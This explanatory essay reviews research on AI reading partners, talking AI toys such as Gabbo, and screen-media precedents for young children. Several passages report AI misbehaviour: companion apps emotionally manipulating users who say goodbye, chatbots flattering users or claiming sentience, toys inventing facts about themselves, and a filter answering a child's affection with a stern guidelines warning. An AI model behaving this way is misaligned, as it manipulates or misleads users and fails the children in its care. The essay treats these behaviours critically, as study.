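The children talked a lot with StoryPal, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that they learned more than they would have from an ordinary story. Their parents liked having it when they were busy but said it should not replace reading together. He et al. also describe an experiment with Mathemyths, a language model that makes up stories with preschoolers and works mathematical words into them. Children learned the words about as well from it as from a person telling stories.

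*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) reports the most informative test of a language model as a reading partner. The trial randomly assigned 67 children aged 5 to 8 who were learning English as a foreign language to read an e-book with an AI partner or with a parent. The AI group understood the text better, and the two groups did about equally well at learning words and retelling the story, both immediately and in a later test.

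The children who read with their parents showed more emotion and talked more about the story, much as the American children had with the adult, while those who read with the AI paid closer attention to the book. Both patterns could be good for a child, and a comprehension test measures only some of the benefits of reading with a parent.

The adults in this trial were the children's own parents, unlike those in Xu's story experiment. But the AI had a programme of questions and hints, and many of the parents were presumably reading in a language that was foreign to them too. A specially designed AI may therefore be a good substitute when parents struggle with the language of the book. The trial can't show whether the AI would compare as well with a parent reading in the family's own language.

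Xu has also worked with Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) to study how language models could tailor story reading to each child, which parents value highly but existing AI tools do only to a limited extent. There is still little evidence on whether such tailoring keeps working over time. Luo and colleagues list this among the main gaps in the research, along with the work families do when a system gets something wrong. They also found that parents and professionals still had to interpret what the models produced and decide how to use it.

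### When the child asks the question

A child using a general chatbot usually starts the conversation herself. If she asks why snakes shed their skin, the chatbot immediately explains that the snake has outgrown the old one. Elinor would first have found out what she already thought, then used the tight shirt comparison to lead her to the same answer. The chatbot's explanation may be just as good, but the chatbot normally doesn't check whether she has understood it, and she hasn't had to work anything out.

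The benefits of Elinor and the talking storybook therefore don't automatically carry over to ChatGPT. In an article from the Harvard Graduate School of Education, Xu similarly says that AI can teach children well if its designers base it on what is known about how people learn. Current chatbots can ask questions and give hints if an adult tells them to, but a six-year-old who wants to know about snakes is unlikely to give that instruction.

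An explanation also has to suit the child. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions at elementary-school, high-school and graduate-school levels. Adults who did not know the intended level judged which level each answer suited, and were right only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. They judged most of the answers to be at high-school level. For 40 questions, the researchers also looked for suitable explanations on the web, and 79% of these were judged to be at the intended level.

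This shows that asking for a simple answer does not guarantee one, but it is weak evidence about six-year-olds today. The model dates from June 2023, and newer ones are probably better at giving simple answers. No children took part, and "elementary" meant an adult whose schooling had stopped at about the age of ten. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to leave out ornamental words, because it kept adding phrases such as "playing in the park" to its elementary answers. That instruction may have removed some of the details that would have made the answers sound right for a child.

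Elinor avoids part of the problem by asking questions. The answers show whether the child has understood, and a hint makes the question easier if not. A chatbot that gives one long explanation and stops gets no answers to check the child's understanding.

### Curiosity and ready-made answers

Some parents and teachers worry that children who can get any answer at once will wonder less and give up sooner when something is hard. The television experiment offers some support for their reasoning, because children who had to try an answer learned more than those who just watched, even when Elinor's reply ignored what they had said. If the attempt itself helps, a child who always gets the answer first misses that benefit.

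Whether a chatbot's answer replaces a child's own effort depends on what she would have done without it. A six-year-old can't work out for herself why the sky is blue, and if the adults around her are busy or don't know, she may get no answer without a chatbot. An explanation can also lead her to a better question, and the chatbot will still answer her tenth "why?". But if she asks whether a grape floats while standing next to a full sink, or what seven and five make when she was about to count on her fingers, the answer replaces something she could have done, and probably enjoyed.

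Xu's experiments measured what children understood and how engaged they were during the session. They don't show whether the children asked more questions the next day or kept trying longer at a hard puzzle. To test the worry directly, researchers could give some children immediate answers and others hints, then measure how long each group worked on a new problem without help.

Guo and Gao (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Generative AI-Assisted Preschool Instruction and Children's Creative Learning Engagement*, a survey of 486 preschool teachers in three Chinese provinces who had all used generative AI in their work. Each teacher described their own use of AI and rated one randomly chosen child. Some teachers used AI interactively, for example to make up stories with the children. Others used it passively, for example by letting AI-generated content replace talking with the children.

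Teachers who reported more passive use rated the child as less interested in learning for its own sake and less engaged in creative activities. The direct link between passive use and engagement was modest, at −0.21 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and lower interest accounted for a further −0.11. Interactive use had no direct link with engagement, but it was linked to greater interest, which in turn was linked to more engagement.

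The survey can't show that passive teaching caused any of this, because Guo and Gao surveyed only teachers, and only once. A teacher with a restless, uninterested class may put on an AI-generated video because nothing else has worked, and a teacher who is tired of the job may rely on videos and also rate children harshly. The passive use in the survey also mostly meant children watching or listening, which is quite different from a child asking a chatbot a question out of curiosity.

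Among teachers who thought they interacted well with the children, the indirect link from passive AI use through lower interest to engagement was too weak to distinguish from zero. A lively conversation after the video might make up for a dull video, though these teachers were judging their own conversations.

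## Gabbo, a talking AI toy

Gabbo is a soft toy without a screen, shaped like a small blue games console with legs. It uses a language model to answer whatever a child says to it and has no set story or science lesson, unlike the reading partners that Ying Xu and her colleagues built. Gabbo's maker, Curio, also sells two similar toys, Grem and Grok (not the chatbot of the same name).

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported on 14 children aged three to five whom they had filmed playing with Gabbo. Most of the children liked it, but it often misheard them, spoiled their pretend games and answered badly when they talked about feelings. The study documents these faults well, but it covered only a first meeting with adults nearby, so it can't show whether such a toy changes how children get on with the people around them.

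### How the researchers studied it

The project, AI in the Early Years, lasted a year. Its researchers, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, had little earlier work to build on. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* reports that a search of four databases returned 346 results, but only seven were suitable studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. According to Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, all seven came out between 2019 and 2022, before large language models had spread to toys. The studies contained little or no evidence about children's development or mental health. Companies nevertheless sold an estimated 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025.

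The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how the team next surveyed early-years staff, then held focus groups and workshops with staff and with 19 leaders of children's charities. The team filmed the 14 children with Gabbo at children's centres in London and afterwards interviewed each child and a parent. The interviews included drawing, which gives young children something to talk about. The study focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage, and a child poverty charity supported it.

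With so few children, the researchers could record exactly what each one said and how the toy replied. But the study is too small to show how common any of its findings are. If a toy caused serious trouble for one child in 20, a group of 14 would have about an even chance of including no such child. The oldest children were five, so most of the observations are of children a little younger than those who have just started school.

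### "I love you"

One five-year-old cuddled Gabbo and told it she loved it. The toy replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," and asked how she would like to proceed. Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, calls her Charlotte, gives her age as four, and attributes the reply to a filter meant to keep OpenAI's language model suitable for children.

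The reply sounds like a warning to an adult who has typed something improper. Charlotte probably didn't know what "adhere" or "guidelines" meant. If she understood any of it, she would have thought she had done something wrong, without knowing what.

Her mother might have said "I love you too", which would have shown Charlotte that her affection was welcome and returned. A toy can't truthfully say that it loves her. In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), Gibson agrees that it shouldn't say so, but she thinks the filter overcompensated. She suggests the toy could call the remark sweet, explain that it is just a toy and a bot without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug.

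That would be much kinder and still honest. Gibson wants to test such replies with families first. This seems wise, because a child who hears that a toy has no feelings "like you do" may conclude that it has feelings of some other kind.

### "I'm sad"

When a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad," the toy misheard him as saying "you're sad", as Dezeen explains. It answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going," and asked what they should talk about next. The reply is less callous than it looks, because it would be reasonable to say to a child who thought his toy was unhappy.

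The boy couldn't know that. As far as he could tell, he had said he was sad, and his toy had told him not to worry and changed the subject. The researchers note that this may have suggested to him that his sadness was unimportant.

A more capable language model alone would not have solved the problem, because the model receives only the words that the speech recognition software passes to it. This software often transcribes young children's speech poorly, as it did in one of Xu's experiments.

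Adults mishear children too, but they have other clues to what a child means. A mother who thought her son had said "you're sad" would see his face, and perhaps the tower of bricks that had just fallen over, and ask what was the matter. She could then name the feeling, comfort him and help him rebuild the tower. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes such exchanges as "serve and return", the term that Harvard's Center on the Developing Child uses for the back-and-forth with a caregiver that helps a child's brain develop. Gabbo replied to the boy, but its reply had nothing to do with how he felt.

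A toy could avoid the worst of this by checking what it heard whenever a child seems to mention being sad, hurt or frightened. Asking "Did you say you're sad?" would have given the boy a chance to correct it, although the toy still couldn't have seen the bricks or picked him up.

### An imaginary present

When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. According to Restin, the same girl also tried to put the toy to bed, and it told her that it never got tired and was always ready for more fun.

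Both replies are true but useless in a pretend game, which depends on two players agreeing to treat something as real when both know it isn't. A grandfather would shake the invisible box, guess it was a hat and ask whether he could open it. The girl could then decide it was really a frog. She would be making up a story with him and finding out what each of them imagined.

A current language model can easily write the grandfather's lines, so the failure probably comes from how the company set up the toy. The company may have had a good reason for that setup. Goodacre told Spichak that children might not understand that the toy has no real emotions, and a toy that says it is sleepy could add to the confusion.

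Curio's toys are not always literal, though. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, researchers at the University of Washington gave Gabbo, Grem and Grok to eight children aged 6 to 11. Grok said its birthday was 28 August and proposed a rocket party. Another toy said its favourite number was seven, which delighted three of the children, one of whom hugged it. These toys will apparently make things up about themselves, yet Gabbo declined to join a child's pretend game. It would be better if the toys joined in pretend games and didn't invent facts about themselves. A reply such as "Let's pretend I'm opening it. What's inside?" is honest and keeps the game going.

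One pretend game with Gabbo did work. Charlotte got it to join her in a spaceship race, and it suggested a countdown and said "Three". She said "Two, one", and it finished with "Blast off!" This game may have worked when the others didn't because counting down takes only words, while opening a present or going to bed takes a body.

The toy was also bad at playing with more than one person. *A super-duper awesome pet*, an academic account of the play sessions, reports that the children wanted to include others in their games, but the toy sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. It also didn't listen while it was talking, and it could start speaking again when a child paused for a second to think. Several children became visibly frustrated.

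### When a child confides in a toy

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to a character or machine that can't return it. Children have long had such attachments to people and animals on television. Shah and Murphy-Reuter argue that AI toys are different because they respond to what a particular child says, remember it, and can praise or comfort her. The attachment is still one-sided, because the toy can't care about the child.

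Goodacre is mainly concerned that AI toys often call themselves children's friends when the children are only beginning to learn what friendship is. A six-year-old who believes her toy is a friend might tell it at bedtime that her best friend has stopped playing with her. The toy might mishear her, or say something cheerful and offer a game. She would get little comfort, but having told somebody, she might not tell her father, who would have hugged her and spoken to her teacher. He would hear her chatting through the bedroom door and not realize she was upset. If this happens often, she may learn to take her troubles to a toy that can't help with them, without her parents knowing about them.

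Her father might find out from Curio's app, which keeps a written log of conversations. However, Curio's *The Truth About AI Toys and Emotional Attachment* says the company deletes the audio immediately after transcribing it. If the log uses the same transcription as the toy, it would contain the same mistakes. The parents of the boy who said "I'm sad" would read "you're sad" and have no recording to check it against.

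Some experts fear that the harm could go beyond missed comfort. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who works on early brain development at the University of Chicago, warns of raising "children who attach to machines more easily than one another". Common Sense Media says companies deliberately design these toys to form emotional bonds, and that a companion that always agrees can make real relationships seem difficult. Suskind argues elsewhere, as Shah and Murphy-Reuter report, that children benefit from the friction of real friendships because they have to deal with other people's needs and learn to make up after a quarrel.

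The Washington study shows how children can behave when a toy doesn't object to being treated badly. Some children called the toys "ugly" and "dumb" and joked about throwing them in the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised, and the teasing got worse. One boy repeatedly said he wanted to "kill" Grok, which seems to have misheard him as saying something about rocks and continued the conversation. A classmate would have cried, hit back or walked off. These children won't necessarily treat classmates the same way, since children are rough with ordinary dolls too. They were also playing in small groups, so they may have meant some of the insults to make the others laugh.

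The Cambridge study directly supports only part of Goodacre's concern. It shows that a child may tell a toy about his feelings and get a poor answer, but it can't show that he would then keep those feelings from adults, because in this case adults were in the room.

### What affection for a toy might mean

Children in the Cambridge study hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek. The University of Cambridge presents this as support for parents' and teachers' worries about parasocial relationships. It is weak support, because children hug ordinary soft toys too. Goodacre stresses that the children may have been using their imaginations, although she also sees potential for an unhealthy relationship. To find out whether the talking made a difference, the researchers would have needed to watch the same children with a similar toy that didn't talk.

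A child may love an AI toy in the same way she loves a toy rabbit, without expecting it to do what a parent does, such as collect her from school.

One family's experience suggests that an AI toy can also be more than a doll. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe two children, aged five and six, who named their AI toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and tucked it into a doll's bed beside their stuffed animals. This was ordinary doll play, but days later one of them mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. When the battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask a grown-up, and he began searching the house.

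Confiding in a toy doesn't have to replace confiding in people, either. The children in the Washington study also finished comic strips about imaginary problems with AI toys. In one, the toy calls a child a crybaby. A girl called Sofia drew the child confronting the toy and then asking her sister for help. In another, the toy gives away a secret. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, while a girl thought it should apologise and decided not to tell it any more secrets.

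These children could tell when a toy had failed them, and at least one thought of a person to turn to. But the researchers had written the stories so that the toy's failure was obvious. A child has less reason to look for someone else when a toy cheerfully changes the subject. Only three of the eight children were under eight, and all eight belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, so they were probably more used to criticising it than most children.

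Most parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, which reports the consultation with early-years staff, found that staff accepted that the toys might have a role in language but thought it inappropriate for the toys to act as friends. Of the staff surveyed, 69% said their sector needed more guidance.

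The distinction between language and friendship is sensible, since a toy can teach a child new words without claiming to be her friend. The report's recommendations reflect this distinction. According to The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, one recommendation is that regulators should limit how far toys can affirm friendship with young children. The Cambridge team did not test whether Gabbo improved anyone's speech, so the language benefit was only an expectation.

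Curio accepts some of the critics' case. In an article that discusses the Washington study but not the Cambridge one, the company says that children get attached faster and more deeply to a toy that answers than to a stuffed animal. It doesn't think this is automatically bad, and says it depends on how a child uses the toy and what the toy starts to replace. It also cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of parents worried that an AI toy would take time away from friends and family.

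The same article says that toy makers must avoid making toys that act sad when a child wants to stop playing. A toy-safety report found this fault in some products in November 2025. The Washington children instead had trouble switching their toys off. Curio's toys were supposed to switch off at the words "go to sleep", but not at "go to bed". One boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

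### Longer stays at home

Children's excitement about a new toy usually fades, so a first meeting may make them look more attached than they will be a month later. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) reviews studies in which children lost interest in robots over a couple of months. In one study, eight- and nine-year-olds saw a robot as most human-like when they first met it, though some went on seeing it that way. But a child may need weeks to get into the habit of telling a toy her troubles, and a single session would miss that.

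Few researchers have followed young children for longer than the Cambridge study did. In *ELLA*, the closest study to it in children's age and technology, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a storytelling robot in the homes of ten children aged 4 to 6 for eight days. Zhao and McEwen followed an older robot for years.

| Study | Children | Machine | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | 14, aged 3–5 | Gabbo | First meeting |
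| *Toys that listen, talk, and play* | 8, aged 6–11 | Gabbo, Grem and Grok | Two sessions |
| Antony and colleagues | 10, aged 4–6 | Storytelling robot with a language model | Eight days at home |
| Zhao and McEwen | 19 families, children aged 3–6 at the start | Reading robot from 2021 | Several months, with interviews four years later |

Parents in the study by Antony and colleagues chose four words, such as "clumsy" or "sympathy", and the robot, ELLA, worked them into stories about whatever the child liked. The children heard about 14 stories each, and by the end they knew on average 2.6 more of the four words than at the start. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from parents, who knew which words their children were learning. Still, children used the words outside ELLA's stories. One four-year-old answered "Perseverance...and gumption!" when a parent,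 reading to her about a girl who kept trying to ride a bike, asked what that was called.

This supports the hope that AI toys can help with language. Eight of the nine children who rated ELLA said they liked or loved it. The ninth, four-year-old Andrew, did not, because "she doesn't want to talk to me". One day the software had failed to recognise his request for another story, and on the last day ELLA had only a goodbye story for him. He had taken the recognition error, at least in part, as a sign that the robot didn't like talking to him. This was one boy in ten, but it shows how a technical fault can hurt a child who thinks of a machine as a person.

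ELLA could also miss what a child wanted to share. After a story about a pink axolotl, a kind of salamander, the four-year-old who had learned "gumption" asked the robot to wait while she fetched her toy axolotl. It praised her "bright pink idea" and asked how the axolotl in the story had used her gumption. When the girl came back and showed it the toy, it began explaining what gumption meant instead of responding to the toy.

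Parents or siblings were present for most sessions with ELLA, but the robot couldn't tell speakers apart, and background noise led to mistakes. Some families therefore hushed the other children, asked them to play elsewhere or moved the robot into a bedroom. Gabbo also has trouble with several speakers, so it might lead families to keep siblings out of play at home, even if the child doesn't find the toy more appealing than them. ELLA also prompted conversations between people. After a story about a giraffe, for example, Andrew went to his father with more questions.

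Zhao and McEwen's study covers the longest period. In 2021, 20 families with a child aged 3 to 6 had kept a reading robot at home for several months. Four years later, 18 of the 19 families the researchers could reach still had it, although the children had outgrown its lessons. Many still charged it or used it to play music, and families spoke of it with affection. This suggests that attachment to a talking machine can last, but families also keep old toys that don't talk, such as teddy bears, and some people keep a working device because throwing it out seems wasteful. The robot also predated today's AI toys, so the study can't show how attached a child might become to one that remembers her and talks about anything.

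None of these studies shows whether children became lonelier, made fewer friends or told their parents less. The newer *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), in which children designed and tested AI characters on a website, also relied on short workshops, so it can't show how relationships develop over time. According to Shah and Murphy-Reuter, a team at Boston Children's Hospital looked through more than 30 reports and policy papers on children and AI and found that only about 5% of them, probably two documents, examined relationships and attachment.

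### Company for older children

There is more evidence about older children who use chatbots for company, though Ofcom's November survey found that few do. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) cites a study in which some teenagers who began using companion chatbots for fun or creative projects became strongly attached to them and used them too much. According to the paper, such findings can't be applied directly to younger children.

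There are good reasons for this caution. A teenager usually finds a chatbot herself and can talk to it privately on her phone, perhaps for advice about a boyfriend or for company late at night. A six-year-old typically has an AI toy because an adult bought it, and she talks to it aloud, often with family around. This may give her more protection than the teenager has, but she also understands less about what she is talking to and depends more on adults noticing when she is unhappy.

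"Company" also means something different for a six-year-old. If a survey asked parents whether their child used an AI toy for company, nearly all who owned one might say yes, because soft toys are meant to keep children company. Researchers would learn very little from those answers about whether the children were lonely.

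## What carries over from television, tablets and social media

Before AI toys existed, people worried that television would replace family talk, that small children couldn't learn properly from a screen, that companies would exploit children's love of cartoon characters, and that apps would keep children watching longer than they meant to. Researchers have tested these worries for decades, mostly in toddlers and teenagers. The research on lost family conversation and on designs that prolong use is the most relevant to a six-year-old using a chatbot. The research on social media gets more attention but is less relevant.

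### Time taken from talk

Displacement means time with a medium replaces time spent on something else. A child watching television usually isn't talking with her parents, and young children learn much of their language from that talk.

*Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Haag and colleagues, 2024) followed 220 Australian families while the children were one to three years old. Every six months, each child spent a day wearing a vest with a small recorder in its pocket. Software counted the words adults spoke nearby, the sounds the child made and the exchanges between them. Researchers listened to any electronic noise to tell whether it came from a screen or something else, such as a microwave.

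In the study by Brushe and colleagues, three-year-olds spent nearly three hours of the recorded day with a screen on. Each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer sounds from the child and 1.1 fewer exchanges between them. The researchers estimated that a child with average screen time lost up to 194 exchanges a day, which would be a large loss given that the children averaged 734.

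These figures depend on statistical adjustment for the child's age, the mother's education and other differences between families. Without adjustment, three-year-olds with more screen time had about as many exchanges as the others and made slightly more sounds. Adjusting is sensible, but when it reverses a result, the conclusion depends heavily on having adjusted for the right differences.

An older study that Brushe and colleagues cite partly avoids this problem by comparing the same child's days of heavy and light television. Among 329 children aged up to four, children heard 770 fewer words from adults for each extra hour of audible television. Differences between families can't easily explain that, although a parent might both talk less and leave the television on when exhausted.

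It is less certain that the lost talk harms children's language. *Children of the 2020s* (Fish, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the parents of 4,758 English two-year-olds. Children with the most screen time, around five hours a day, could say 53% of 34 common words, compared with 65% for those with the least. The gap was much wider for activities such as reading and singing, with children whose families did the most of these saying 74% of the words and those whose families did the fewest saying 44%. Several news outlets reported that screens damage toddlers' speech, then amended their articles after Full Fact's *Government research doesn’t prove screen time ‘damages’ toddlers’ speech* (2026) pointed out that something else, such as low income, could explain both the higher screen time and the smaller vocabularies.

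If screens displace these activities, families who use screens more should do less of them. The Education Policy Institute's *Babies and screen time* (2026) checked this for the same group of children at nine months old. About 76% of parents looked at picture books with their baby every day at each level of screen time up to two hours, including none, and the share fell only above that. Daily pretend play was slightly more common with one to two hours of screen time than with less. Trips outside, however, fell from 80% of babies with no screen time to 60% of those with more than three hours. Displacement seems to matter at high levels of screen time, but an hour of television doesn't necessarily replace an hour of reading.

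*Children's screen use and school readiness at 4-6 years* reports that each extra daily hour of screen time was associated with 14% higher odds that a child was poorly prepared for school, though the effects on language and communication were small. The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group, a panel of experts advising the British government, concluded in *Screen use by children aged under five* (2026) that the harms linked to longer screen time were mostly small and that some were probably causal.

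Conversational AI could also displace talk with parents, though a child speaks to an AI toy, whereas she is often quiet while watching a cartoon. A recorder like the one in the Australian study could therefore pick up plenty of sounds from her even if she was talking less with her parents.

Total time could also be misleading. A six-year-old who asks a smart speaker ten questions a day might use it for only five minutes, which would hardly show up in a survey of screen time. But any of those questions could have started a conversation with her father, who might have told her a story of his own. If he was at work, or would have said he didn't know, she has lost much less. To find out which case is more common, researchers would have to record families before and after they get a talking device and track whom the child talks to and how often.

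### Learning from a screen

Very young children learn less from a person on video than from the same person in the room, which researchers call the video deficit. *Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) combined 59 reports on children up to age six and found an average gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap was about half as large after age three, according to Education Week (2020). Strouse and Samson warn that the true gap may be smaller than measured, because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published.

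One likely reason is that a toddler has to understand that a flat picture stands for real things elsewhere. Another is that a person on a recording can't use the child's name, follow her gaze or wait when she looks away, so the child has little reason to think the message is meant for her.

*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which an adult told two-year-olds where to find a hidden object. The children followed the directions about three times as often when the adult was in the room as when she was on television. In a follow-up, the woman on the screen could see and hear the child through a live link. She first spent five minutes chatting, playing Simon Says and sending the child to find a sticker under the child's chair. Two-year-olds then used her directions about as well as those of someone in the room.

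In an experiment described in *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, toddlers aged 24 to 30 months heard invented verbs such as "meeping" from an adult in the room, an adult on video chat who responded to what they said and did, or a recording of an adult chatting with a different child. They learned the verbs from video chat but not from the recording. The researchers credit the responsiveness of the exchange, according to Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds*.

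Responsiveness isn't always enough, though. Troseth and colleagues tested 176 toddlers, aged about two or two and a half, by having a woman look into a bucket and name an object the child couldn't see. Both age groups learned the name from a responsive woman in the room, and the older group learned it even when she was unresponsive. Neither group learned it from video, although half of the children who saw the woman on a screen had a live link. The task was hard, and nobody had played games with the children over the link beforehand. Toddlers may need practice before they treat a person on a screen as someone who is talking to them.

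By age four, children can learn about as much from a story on a screen as from one read in person. Gaudreau, King and colleagues (2020), in *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading*, randomly assigned 58 four-year-olds to hear a story in person, over video chat or from a recording in which the reader asked questions and paused. All three groups understood the story and learned its words about equally well. The children answered more often when the reader could hear them, as children in Xu's experiments did with Elinor. Groups of about 20 are too small to detect a modest advantage in learning. Xu's larger experiment found a small advantage when Elinor's replies fitted the child's answers.

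Children aged four to six can also apply what they learn on a screen away from it. *Molecular and Neurobiological Imbalance from the Use of Technological Devices* describes a study in which this age group, unlike younger children, transferred a skill from an app to real objects.

By age six, children have largely outgrown the video deficit and can learn from a voice in a speaker, even when what it says is wrong. A toddler who can't learn a new word from a screen is also less likely to learn a false fact from one.

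The toddler experiments also don't show that a machine's replies work like a person's, because the contingent partner was an attentive adult who could see the child. The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group describes a contingent reply as prompt, appropriate and meaningful. When Gabbo misheard the boy who said he was sad, its reply was prompt and fitted the words it had picked up, but was not appropriate to how he felt.

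### Characters who teach and sell

Children can become attached to a character they see every day. Programme makers have used this attachment to teach children, and companies have used it to sell products.

There is encouraging evidence that screen media can teach young children. *Getting a Read on Ready To Learn Media* (Hurwitz, 2019) combined 45 evaluations of programmes and games that the US Department of Education had funded, covering 24,624 young children. Those who used them gained about a month and a half of extra literacy learning. A review of 63 studies of screen media and vocabulary, summarised by EdCentral, found a modest benefit in experiments (0.30) but almost no link in studies of children's ordinary use (0.07). Children can learn words from a good programme that a researcher has chosen, but they may learn much less from what they normally watch.

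These figures measure the effect of a whole programme, so they don't show how much of the learning came from attachment. Familiarity does seem to help children join in. Gaudreau and colleagues cite a study in which three- and five-year-olds who already knew *Blue's Clues* were more likely to answer its characters' questions. But in Xu's largest experiment every group watched Elinor, so liking her can't explain why the children who talked with her learned more.

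Companies that market to children rely on the same affection, and on children not recognising an advertisement. The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group says that children under five can't clearly tell when something is an advert or a manipulative design, and that companies reach them through branded games.

The advertising on a cereal packet with a cartoon character is the same for everyone, and parents can see it. A talking toy could include advertising in its answers. If a six-year-old asked what she should want for her birthday, it could suggest another toy from the same company, in the same voice that had just told her about dinosaurs. Older children and adults might suspect a motive. A small experiment by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi suggests that six-year-olds may believe a machine that seems loving as readily as one that seems clever. The technology doesn't prevent such recommendations,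 so whether children hear them depends on the company's choices and the rules it has to follow.

### Designs that make it hard to stop

Autoplay starts the next video before a child has decided to watch it, and a feed has no end. Critics argue that these designs remove natural stopping points. The British advisers recommend that parents keep under-fives away from scrolling and fast, short videos, though they acknowledge that the evidence is limited.

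A chatbot usually waits for the user to say something, so it doesn't have autoplay in the ordinary sense. But it never runs out of things to talk about, and *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) compares this to the older designs. The paper also describes how a chatbot can seem to care whether the user leaves, a pressure that a list of videos can't exert as easily.

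*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. A language model chatted briefly with each app and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never replied manipulatively, so companies can build companion apps that don't do this.

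The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people in the conversation. After chatting with a chatbot for 15 minutes, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and each received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.2 | 16 |
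| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 |

The abstract reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, measured in messages, but even the most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a plain goodbye. The reasons they stayed are more worrying, because curiosity and anger explained the extra messages and enjoyment didn't. Many of those who kept writing were polite (one told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough"), and three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

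All these people were adults who knew they were talking to software. A six-year-old whose parents have taught her not to walk away while someone is speaking might find it harder to leave, especially if the toy says it will be lonely. Nobody has tested this as carefully in young children, and it would be hard to do ethically.

Follow-up questions are harder to judge, because good teachers ask them too. Children tend to like conversational programs that behave like teachers, according to *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025), and a guiding question can help children who don't know how to phrase their own.

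*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, counts a reply as a hook if it holds back information it could give immediately, leaves a topic open so that the user will return, or makes the user feel guilty for being away. By these criteria, "I know a secret about snakes, but I'll tell you tomorrow" is a hook, but "Why do you think the snake's old skin got too tight?" is a fair question because it helps the child understand what she asked about. The test also marks "It's so great to see you!" as undesirable, though primary school teachers routinely greet children this way, so a toy that passed perfectly might seem rather cold.

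A chatbot's memory is useful for similar reasons and carries similar risks. A reading partner that remembers which words a child found difficult can help her practise them. Research cited in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) found that people consider chatbots that refer to earlier conversations more personal and supportive, and that follow-up questions lead people to reveal more. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers, warns that attentive replies and a stable personality can strengthen attachment. It recommends giving users control over what a chatbot remembers. A six-year-old can't manage such a setting, so her parents would have to.

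Chatbots can learn to flatter without anyone planning it, because developers train them on the replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. De Freitas and colleagues note that flattery may please users in the short term while distorting their beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that heavy users' conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. They also went on longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. This doesn't show that such messages kept people talking, since someone already absorbed in a conversation may both prompt them and stay longer. These heavy users also differ greatly from a young child asking a chatbot a factual question.

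### The argument over social media

People who think social media harmed young people argue that teenagers moved their friendships onto phones, spent less time together in person and became unhappier. They add that studies of individuals can miss part of the harm, because a girl who stays off social media may still be lonely if everyone she would have met after school is at home on a phone.

Some of the better evidence for harm comes from studies that follow the same teenagers over time. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* uses yearly surveys of 1,195 pupils in Melbourne. High depressive symptoms a year later were about six percentage points more common among teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than an hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Cabezas-Klinger, Fernandez-Daza and Mina-Paz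 (2025), in *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents*, also found a positive link across 24 studies, but they looked at exposure to risk factors on social networks rather than use alone.

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, are much more sceptical. They examined 25 influential reviews and found that the links varied widely and came mostly from studies that surveyed young people only once. In two of the reviews, the links were weaker after researchers accounted for earlier mental health. Cause and effect may also be reversed, with teenagers turning to their phones because they feel low. Mansfield and colleagues also cite a report by the US National Academies, which concluded that published research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

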